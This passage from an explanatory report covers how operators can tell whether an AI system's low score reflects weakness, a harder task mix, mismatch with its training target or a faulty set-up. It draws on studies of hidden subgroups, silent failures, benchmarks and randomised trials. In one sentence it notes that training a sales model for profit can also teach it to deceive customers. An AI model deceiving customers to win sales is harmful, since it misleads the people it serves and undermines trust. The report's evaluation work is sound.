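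About 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so those easier cases dominated the overall score. The model had apparently learned to recognise the treatment as well as the disease. It was therefore worst at finding untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

A rare group can also account for most of a model's errors. Another model found 98.1 per cent of hip fractures overall but only 91.1 per cent of cervical ones. The published counts imply that it missed about 12 of 643 fractures and that about 7 of those 12 were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13 per cent of the cases.

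Such groups are hard to find. Experts can label subtypes in advance, but they may leave out the one that matters. They can also search a model's errors for patterns, but someone has to notice the pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a simple clustering algorithm, which sorts similar images together without being told what to look for. Among the collapsed lungs, it produced a high-error cluster in which 17 per cent of patients had a drain and a low-error cluster in which 84 per cent did. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, it did not separate the known groups well.

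Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. They used a general-purpose image model to turn each picture into a list of numbers, combined these with the predictions of the classifier they were checking, and sorted the pictures into 15 groups. Sorting required no diagnoses or patient information, though measuring accuracy within each group still required diagnoses.

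On chest X-rays, the method consistently found groups on which the classifier was less than 60 per cent accurate, although its accuracy on most groups was around 90 per cent. Splitting the same patients by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group with accuracy that low. The groups the method found did not match the patients' age, sex or ethnicity. An operator that sorts results only by the labels already in its database could likewise miss the worst group.

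The method found a group of 738 photographs of skin lesions on which the classifier was only 5 per cent accurate. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so the classifier must have wrongly flagged nearly all the harmless ones. Because the method groups pictures partly by the classifier's predictions, it may have collected pictures that the classifier labelled malignant. When malignant lesions are rare, most such predictions will be wrong even if the classifier is useful, so the low accuracy is less alarming than it sounds. The method also doesn't describe the groups it finds, so someone still has to work out what the members of each group have in common.

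These studies concern image classifiers whose good averages hid bad results on some groups of images. In the same way, a misassigned system's poor average can hide good results on the work its developer trained it for. The studies do not show how large such hidden groups are in the work that companies give to AI agents.

### When better models do worse on part of the data

Hidden groups can affect which model is the better choice, as well as how well a single model scores. Suppose model A reads 90 per cent of X-rays correctly at one hospital and model B reads 80 per cent. At a second hospital, A is right for 95 per cent of one group of 700 patients but only 50 per cent of another group of 300. B is right for 75 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second. A is still more accurate overall, at 81.5 per cent to B's 73.5, but B would be better for the group of 300.

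Researchers had often found that models which do better in one setting also do better in a new one, a pattern called "accuracy-on-the-line". In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this pattern holds throughout the new data. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on each dataset and recorded each model's accuracy in the original setting and which individual examples it got right in the new one.

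Their method, OODSelect, then looks for a subset of the new examples on which the originally better models do worse. Each example gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the computer adjusts the weights to minimise

correlation(original accuracy, accuracy on selected examples) + λ × (target size − sum of weights)²

The first term is near 1 when the models keep their ranking and falls below 0 when the order tends to reverse. The second term keeps the subset close to the requested size, and λ sets how strictly. The researchers selected examples using some of the models and checked the correlation on others, so the result did not only reflect quirks of the models used for selection.

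The table shows the largest subset found in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The shares are calculated from the published counts.

| New data | Examples | Size of subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides from one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs of objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
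| Wildlife camera pictures | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 across all the chest X-rays, which would make choosing a model by its original accuracy seem safe, but it was −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. Models that did better overall tended to do worse on patients with certain conditions, including an enlarged central chest cavity.

A search for bad subsets may just collect hard or mislabelled examples, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked for this. The examples that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, while random subsets still gave a strong positive one. The negative correlation therefore seems to come from features that help in the original setting and mislead in the new one. The researchers could not always identify those features, and AI models gave inconsistent descriptions of the subsets.

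MIT's news article about the study makes a stronger claim. It quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 per cent of the new data. A negative correlation shows only a tendency for models that do better on average to do worse on the subset, and at −0.60 there will be many exceptions. Salaudeen and colleagues also softened their wording, from saying in their preprint that accuracy-on-the-line is "often" a result of combining different kinds of example to saying in the version published at the NeurIPS conference that it "can be".

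The effect also did not appear in general-purpose models that handle both images and text, which the researchers had not trained on these datasets. Their correlation on the selected X-rays was 0.94. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the models are robust, because both hospitals may have been equally new to them, or the models may have already seen both sets of images. But the finding is strongest for models trained on one narrow task, and nearly all the language models and agents in the six cases are general-purpose, so it is uncertain how far it applies to them.

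### Failures that raise no alarm

Two recent papers argue that ordinary monitoring misses many failures of AI systems in real use. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes seven kinds of failure in agents that run continuously. In one example, a service that supplied customer profiles began to time out, and the software filled the gaps with old or default values. The agent then approved some requests it should have refused, and the logs recorded no errors. Claude's server fault was similar in that the system also kept answering.

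Pandey claims that standard metrics miss four of the seven kinds of failure entirely and detect the other three only after a delay. The claim comes from a table of Pandey's own judgements, and would be important if it came from tests on real failures. Pandey gives no figures for the examples from production, and the experiments use simulated data. The paper's limitations section contradicts its description of the experiments by stating that they all used public benchmark datasets.

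The best-known result from these experiments comes from a simulated recommendation system, whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five weeks while its diversity score fell from 0.20 to 0.03. Pandey had set the accuracy to stay in that range. The diversity score is the number of different categories divided by the number of outputs, and Pandey had reduced the categories from 20 to 3 in every 100 outputs, so the score had to fall by that amount. The experiment illustrates that accuracy can stay level while something else gets worse, but it can't show how often this happens in real systems.

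*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) covers 50 incidents, 36 of them drawn from public records such as court documents and company reports. Bajaj wrote the other 14 as composites and left them out of the main finding. In 19 of the 36 public incidents (53 per cent), no alert went off, and people learned of the failure from an audit, a review or a complaint.

This is better evidence than a simulation, but 53 per cent is not a reliable estimate. Bajaj labelled all the incidents, and Pandey checked 20 of them. Pandey was given definitions of the types of failure and agreed on all 20, but the check apparently did not cover whether an alert had gone off. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of evaluation itself, a category Bajaj defines as silent. Without that category, the figure is 14 of 31, or 45 per cent. The sample also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software,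 in use since 1999, which few people would call AI. Bajaj also cites Pandey's flat accuracy figures as empirical data, although they came from the simulation.

The choice of sources could bias the figure in either direction. A failure that monitoring caught within minutes would rarely end up in court, and one that nobody noticed could not be in the sample.

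## How to test whether the system or its assignment is at fault

An operator usually can't find the cause of a low score by studying the score more closely. It needs results that the fleet's normal work doesn't produce, such as how the system does on the work its developer trained it for, and how the other systems would have done with its tasks. Six steps can supply them:

1. State the claim in question and the system's training target.
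2. Run reference tasks in the deployed setting.
3. Give every system the same sample of live work.
4. Assign some live tasks at random.
5. Report the results by type of task.
6. Change the tools, the instructions or the training, one at a time.

Researchers and companies already use each step on its own, but the combination is not an established standard, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of more than 40 experts from government, universities, civil society and industry, who treated standardised methods for evaluating agents as something the field still has to develop.

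### Start from the claim

Lin and colleagues recommend first deciding what claim or decision is at stake, then working out what evidence it needs. Companies often start instead with the numbers they already collect and look for something to conclude from them. A low score may be enough to justify taking a system off a job, but calling the system weak also requires evidence from the work its developer trained it for.

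Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that lists five things an evaluator must specify before using operational data to compare systems. The table applies the contract to the claim that the hypothetical research system, which closed four support tickets an hour, is worse at support than the other nine.

| Requirement | What it covers | What the operator might write |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The capability, and why the measured outcome represents it | Solving the customer's problem, measured by customers who don't come back within a week |
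| Exposure | The opportunities to succeed or fail | Every ticket assigned, including any the system passed on |
| Domain | The conditions the claim applies to | Billing questions in English, not support in general |
| Capture | How people or software record and classify outcomes | Who marks a ticket as closed, and whether reopened tickets count |
| Governance | Access to data, choice of comparison, and independence | Someone other than the vendor chooses the comparison and can check the logs |

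The contract is only a concept so far. Lin and colleagues developed it from self-driving data and say its use in other fields needs further study. They also advise planning the evaluation before deployment, because unrecorded information may be impossible to recover later. For a fleet, that means logging each task's type, time limit and outcome, along with the system that received it and that system's model version, tools and instructions.

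The training target has to come from the developer. An operator should ask for it in writing, along with the success rate the developer expects, before the developer sees any results from the job. Otherwise the developer could define the target as whatever the system turned out to do well.

### Check that the system still works as built

Next, the operator runs reference tasks with the tools, instructions and time limits the system has on the job, and grades the results by the standard its training rewarded. If the results are poor, the operator or the developer should repeat the tasks in the developer's own set-up. If the system does well there, its deployed configuration is probably at fault; otherwise, the system is weaker than its developer claimed.

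The reference tasks should be of the same kind as the tasks the developer trained the system on, but not identical to them. If an operator took them from the training data, the system could score too well on them and then seem to have lost ability on the job. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. It contains 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Agents could try out their solutions on some cases, and the benchmark then scored the finished work on hidden ones. On the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison, 14 models scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases.

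Cole and colleagues call this difference the "deployment gap", although both sets of cases belong to the benchmark. They warn that the raw gap doesn't prove that an agent tailored its solution too closely to the cases it could see, because the hidden cases may simply be harder. For one task, designing cheap concrete frames for buildings, they checked this by scoring a fixed set of reference designs on the same two groups of buildings:

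excess gap = (agent's provided score − agent's hidden score) − (reference's provided score − reference's hidden score)

If an agent's score falls from 80 on the provided cases to 60 on the hidden ones, and the reference's score falls from 90 to 80, the hidden cases account for about 10 points of the agent's drop. The other 10 points need a different explanation.

In the real comparison, which covered six models, the agents' gap exceeded that of the best-known designs by 10.7 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9 to 18.7. About half of the excess was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. The raw gap on this task was only 3.1 points across all 14 models. Comparing the agents with the best-known designs therefore seems to have revealed a problem that the raw gap did not show, presumably because those designs did better on the hidden buildings than on the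 provided ones.

An operator can use the same method with anything that stays fixed, such as an older system or an experienced employee. If the new system's success rate is 30 points lower on live work than on the reference tasks, and the older system's is 25 points lower, most of the new system's drop is probably due to the live work being harder. The method fails if the older system or employee gets nearly everything right on both sets of tasks, because their scores then can't show a change in difficulty. It can also mislead if the older system's developer trained it for the live work, because its smaller drop would then partly reflect a better fit.

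### Build a test from the actual job

To compare systems on equal work, an operator can copy a sample of live tasks and have every system attempt all of them, so that none is given the difficult customers by accident.

Turning live work into a fair test takes some care. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, built 94 tests from the work of seven companies, in fields including finance, procurement and healthcare. Their method has four stages:

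- **Partner engagement.** They chose companies with real tasks, experts who could help design the grading, and a willingness to share anonymised data.
- **Requirement elicitation.** They spent about a month with each company finding out what the work involved. One company first described its task as converting Word documents to a data format. The work turned out to include identifying the phases of a clinical trial, extracting rules, matching them to fields in a form and checking constraints.
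- **Task formalisation.** They packaged each task with its instructions, input files and a scoring program, and with reference answers where those existed.
- **Iterative validation.** They tried the tests on leading agents and revised them with the company, usually three or four times.

In one test, an agent receives 24 CVs and must pick six candidates for an internship. The scoring program compares its choices with the people the company interviewed. The instructions combine checkable conditions, such as a previous internship of more than three months, with vague ones, such as a passion for technology. Lu and colleagues kept the vague conditions deliberately because an agent would face them at work.

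Some of the companies raised their standards during the project as the agents improved. An operator that raises its standard partway through testing has to regrade the earlier results, because otherwise a system tested in March under the old standard would have an advantage over one tested in June.

Few companies seem to test this carefully. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 63 per cent had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved their product. About a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria.

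### Let chance assign some of the live work

A copied task can't include a customer who replies, and the medical studies showed that simulated users can be poor substitutes for real ones. For this kind of work, the operator can assign a small share of tasks, say 10 per cent, at random and let the normal rules assign the rest. Within the random share, no system gets harder work except by chance. The operator may want to exclude tasks where a mistake would have serious consequences, but then the results won't apply to those tasks.

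Companies have run such experiments on a large scale. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes one at Alibaba with 647 randomly selected customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. For 17 days in August 2024, workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent on the chats that Alibaba considered suitable for it. They handled the other chats themselves, and the company kept the two types apart. An average over all chats would have included many that the agent never touched.

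*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 commercial websites that comes closer to comparing systems within a fleet. The trial randomly assigned visitors to Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, to an agent running on the general-purpose model GPT-5.2, or to no agent. On some sites, human staff served a fourth group. The two agents had the same chat window, greeting, tools, instructions and filters, and returning visitors got the same agent as before. In the two months before the trial, Tannenbaum ran the assignment software without any agent to check that it produced groups that were alike, which it did on 98 of the 100 sites.

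Among visitors who started a conversation, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6 per cent higher than the general model's (95 per cent interval 16.9 to 26.3). A visitor counted as a conversion if they bought something, booked or became a sales lead. Neither agent is likely to have attracted keener customers, at least on a first visit, because both looked identical until a visitor wrote to them. Counting only visitors who started a conversation therefore probably didn't undo the random assignment.

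The trial's design is more convincing than its result, because Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo and GPT-5.2 was no longer OpenAI's newest model when the trial began in May 2026. Tannenbaum did check returns, complaints and unsupported claims about products. These checks matter because training a model for profit can also teach it to deceive.

### What each pattern of results suggests

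For each type of task, the operator can now compare the system's results on reference tasks with its results on live work. If possible, the operator should grade the live work by both the fleet metric and the standard that the system's training rewarded.

| Explanation | Reference tasks in the deployed set-up | Reference tasks in the developer's set-up | Same live tasks as the other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
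| Weak system | Poor | Poor | Behind on most types |
| Harder task mix | Good | Good | Level with the others |
| Mismatch in the work | Good | Good | Behind on types outside its training target |
| Mismatch in the metric | Good | Good | Behind on the fleet metric, but not by the training standard |
| Bad configuration | Poor | Good | Behind wherever the fault matters |

Real results will often fit more than one row. The operator also can't use reference tasks to distinguish a mismatch from a missing tool that only the live work requires. To do that, the operator has to supply the tool and see whether the live results improve.

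*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses a related problem for ordinary prediction models by splitting a fall in performance into three parts. The first comes from a larger share of examples that are hard but familiar from training, which resembles a harder task mix. The second comes from examples that were rare or absent in training, which resembles mismatch in the work. The third comes from a change in how an example's features relate to its outcome, as when a symptom that used to indicate one disease starts to indicate another. The method has no separate term for a change in the standard of success, so it would not identify a system that does the work well but too slowly for its employer.

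### Change one part of the set-up at a time

A low score that looks like mismatch can come from how a model works with a particular product. Lu and colleagues ran six models in four commercial agent products, which supply the tools and instructions around a model. In OpenAI's Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 on procurement by 79 points to 52 but lost on finance by 46 to 63. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Opus scored 70 on the same finance tasks, so at least part of its trouble in Codex must have come from the combination of model and product. An operator that used only Codex might have concluded, probably wrongly, that Anthropic hadn't trained Opus for finance.

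The product a model runs in can change which model scores higher. In Claude Code, Google's Gemini 3 Pro outscored GPT-5.2 by 11 points overall, but in GitHub Copilot it scored 5 points lower. This is also a reason for caution about Tannenbaum's trial, because identical instructions may still suit one model better than the other.

The product seems to matter somewhat less than the model in Lu and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it matters as much. Opus scored between 53 and 64 overall depending on the product, and GPT-5.2 between 39 and 55, while the six models in Claude Code ranged from 39 to 64. Small differences in these scores mean little, because Lu and colleagues report repeated runs only for the best combination of model and product. They give its score a 95 per cent interval of ±1.83 points, but that is the standard deviation of its three runs. The usual calculation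 for the mean of three runs gives about ±4.5.

A stated time limit can change the result even when it doesn't cut off any work. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four to design an aircraft, it scored 14.3 points higher, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The model had adjusted its pace to the deadline. Another model, GLM-5.3, worked for about the same time and scored the same whether it had eight hours or sixteen.

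A shared deadline can favour one system in a fleet. Across all 26 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 28 points to 22 when both had an eighth of the normal time, but Fable led by 55 to 44 with the full time. An operator that gives every system a short deadline might therefore discard the one that would have done best with more time.

Training is harder to vary, and usually only the developer can do it. Tannenbaum's benchmark tests included Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the base model that was given sales training to make Javo. A gain over that model can only come from the training, whereas a gain over GPT-5.2 could also come from a difference between the underlying models. The website trial had no group that used the base model, so we can't tell from it how much of Javo's lead came from the sales training.

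If two changes might affect each other's results, the operator should test every combination, as in the two-by-two design for the office shop.

### A specialist in the wrong fleet

Suppose a fleet has two systems with equal workloads. The specialist, S, succeeds on 85 per cent of the tasks in its training target and 55 per cent of other tasks. The generalist, G, succeeds on 75 per cent and 70 per cent. Only 10 per cent of the work falls within S's target. If both systems get the same mix, then:

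S = 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 55 = 58 per cent

G = 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 70 = 70.5 per cent

S trails G by 12.5 points overall, and standardising the rates doesn't change the gap because both systems already have the same mix of tasks. The results by task type show the mismatch, with S 10 points better than G on target tasks and 15 points worse on the rest. If S also succeeds on about 85 per cent of its reference tasks in the deployed setting, the operator can rule out a general fault in the set-up.

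The operator still has to decide whether to keep S. S leads G by 10 points on target tasks and trails it by 15 on the others, so on a common mix it does better only if target tasks make up more than 60 per cent of the work. Assigning target tasks to S first lowers this threshold. In a fleet of two, S can take all the target tasks if they make up no more than half of the total, so their share of its work is twice their share of the fleet's. S is then a better choice than a second copy of G if target tasks exceed 30 per cent of the total.

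| Target tasks as a share of all work | Success rate with S and G | Success rate with two copies of G |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| 20% | 68.5% | 71% |
| 30% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| 40% | 74.5% | 72% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 72.5% |

When 10 per cent of the work is S's target work, replacing S raises the fleet's success rate by 5 points. That is a good reason to replace it, but S is not weak. It is the best system available for its target work and would suit a company with more of it.

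Whether to replace S also depends on the size of the fleet. In a fleet of ten, S handles a tenth of the work, so if 10 per cent of all tasks are target tasks, S can work only on those. It would succeed on 85 per cent of them, while a tenth copy of G would succeed on 75 per cent. The operator should therefore keep S in a fleet of ten, even though it should replace S in a fleet of two. The operator needs to recognise target tasks as they arrive, but can make some mistakes, because S remains the better choice as long as more than 60 per cent of the tasks it receives are target tasks.

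### How many tasks the test needs

Most operators would find the number of tasks the hardest part. To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each system needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks of each type. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference between two equally good systems. The 0.84 gives 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists. For rates of 70 and 80 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 tasks per system per task type. Telling 60 from 80 per cent takes only about 80, but telling 75 from 80 takes about 1,090.

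Testing two systems on 290 tasks of each of four types produces 2,320 results to grade. At ten minutes each, a person would need almost 390 hours. Automatic grading saves this time but makes mistakes. If the grader is wrong one time in ten, in both directions, true rates of 70 and 80 per cent would appear as 66 and 74. Because this gap is smaller, the test would need about 510 tasks of each type instead of 290.

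In *AlphaEval*, an automatic grader agreed with one human expert on 85 per cent of judgements and with another on 90 per cent, while the two experts agreed with each other on 85 per cent. That is encouraging, but the grader was Claude Opus 4.6, also the model in the best-scoring combination. Language models sometimes favour their own work, so an operator should preferably use a grader that isn't one of the models being tested.

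The operator can reduce the amount of testing by starting with the reference tasks, since about 30 are enough to detect a fall from a known success rate of 85 per cent to 65. It can also have both systems attempt the same tasks. If one system succeeds and the other fails on 20 per cent of the tasks, about 155 shared tasks are enough to distinguish a success rate of 70 per cent from one of 80.

Random assignment is less efficient for rare types of work. Confirming S's lead on target tasks takes about 250 of them, and if they make up 10 per cent of the queue, S would need about 2,500 random tasks to receive that many. Sampling each type separately and then weighting the results by the real mix is quicker.

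A large number of tasks can also be less informative than it looks. The chats in the Alibaba experiment came from 647 workers, about 1,050 each, and the outcomes of chats by the same worker are probably correlated. If that correlation were only 0.01, the 680,676 chats would carry about as much information for comparing groups of workers as 59,000 independent ones. The same problem arises in a fleet where each customer always gets the same system.

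### Objections

When an employer is deciding whether to keep or replace a system, its own metric is largely all that matters, and it has little reason to ask why the system scores badly. Lu and colleagues similarly recommend that a company choose agents by their results on its own mix of work and consider sending different tasks to different agents.

But the employer still needs to know the cause, because any fault in the set-up would also affect a new system. The metric also has to reflect what the employer values. In *AlphaEval*, Opus 4.6 in Codex had a higher average score than Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code, but its work had a slightly lower estimated value because it did worse in some of the more valuable fields. In the two-system fleet with 10 per cent target work, S would be worth keeping after all if a target task were worth more than six times as much as any other task.

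The objection that general-purpose models have no clear training target is harder to answer, because their developers train them on a huge range of tasks and rarely publish what they rewarded. An operator can estimate the target from the developer's recommended uses and published test results, but these also reflect what the developer chose to advertise. Even without a known target, the test can show that a model does well on some types of work and badly on others with the same tools, which is enough to justify reassigning it. It doesn't establish that mismatch is the cause unless the developer confirms what it trained for or someone compares versions with different training.

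A vendor could also choose the task types on which its system looks best. If its system and a rival are equally good, comparing them on 20 task types gives the vendor's system about a 40 per cent chance of a statistically significant lead on at least one. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers statistical tests for finding groups of cases where a model's performance has fallen by at least a chosen amount, with a controlled rate of false alarms. Its experiments mainly use tabular data, so conversations or code would first need labels that the tests can use.

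A simpler protection is to have someone without a stake in the result define the task types before the test, using only what the operator knows when a task arrives. "Questions about invoices" is acceptable, but "questions that need careful thought" would let someone sort tasks by how well the system did. The operator should then report results for every type. If the vendor later notices that its system is especially good with invoices over $1,000, the operator can test that on new invoices.
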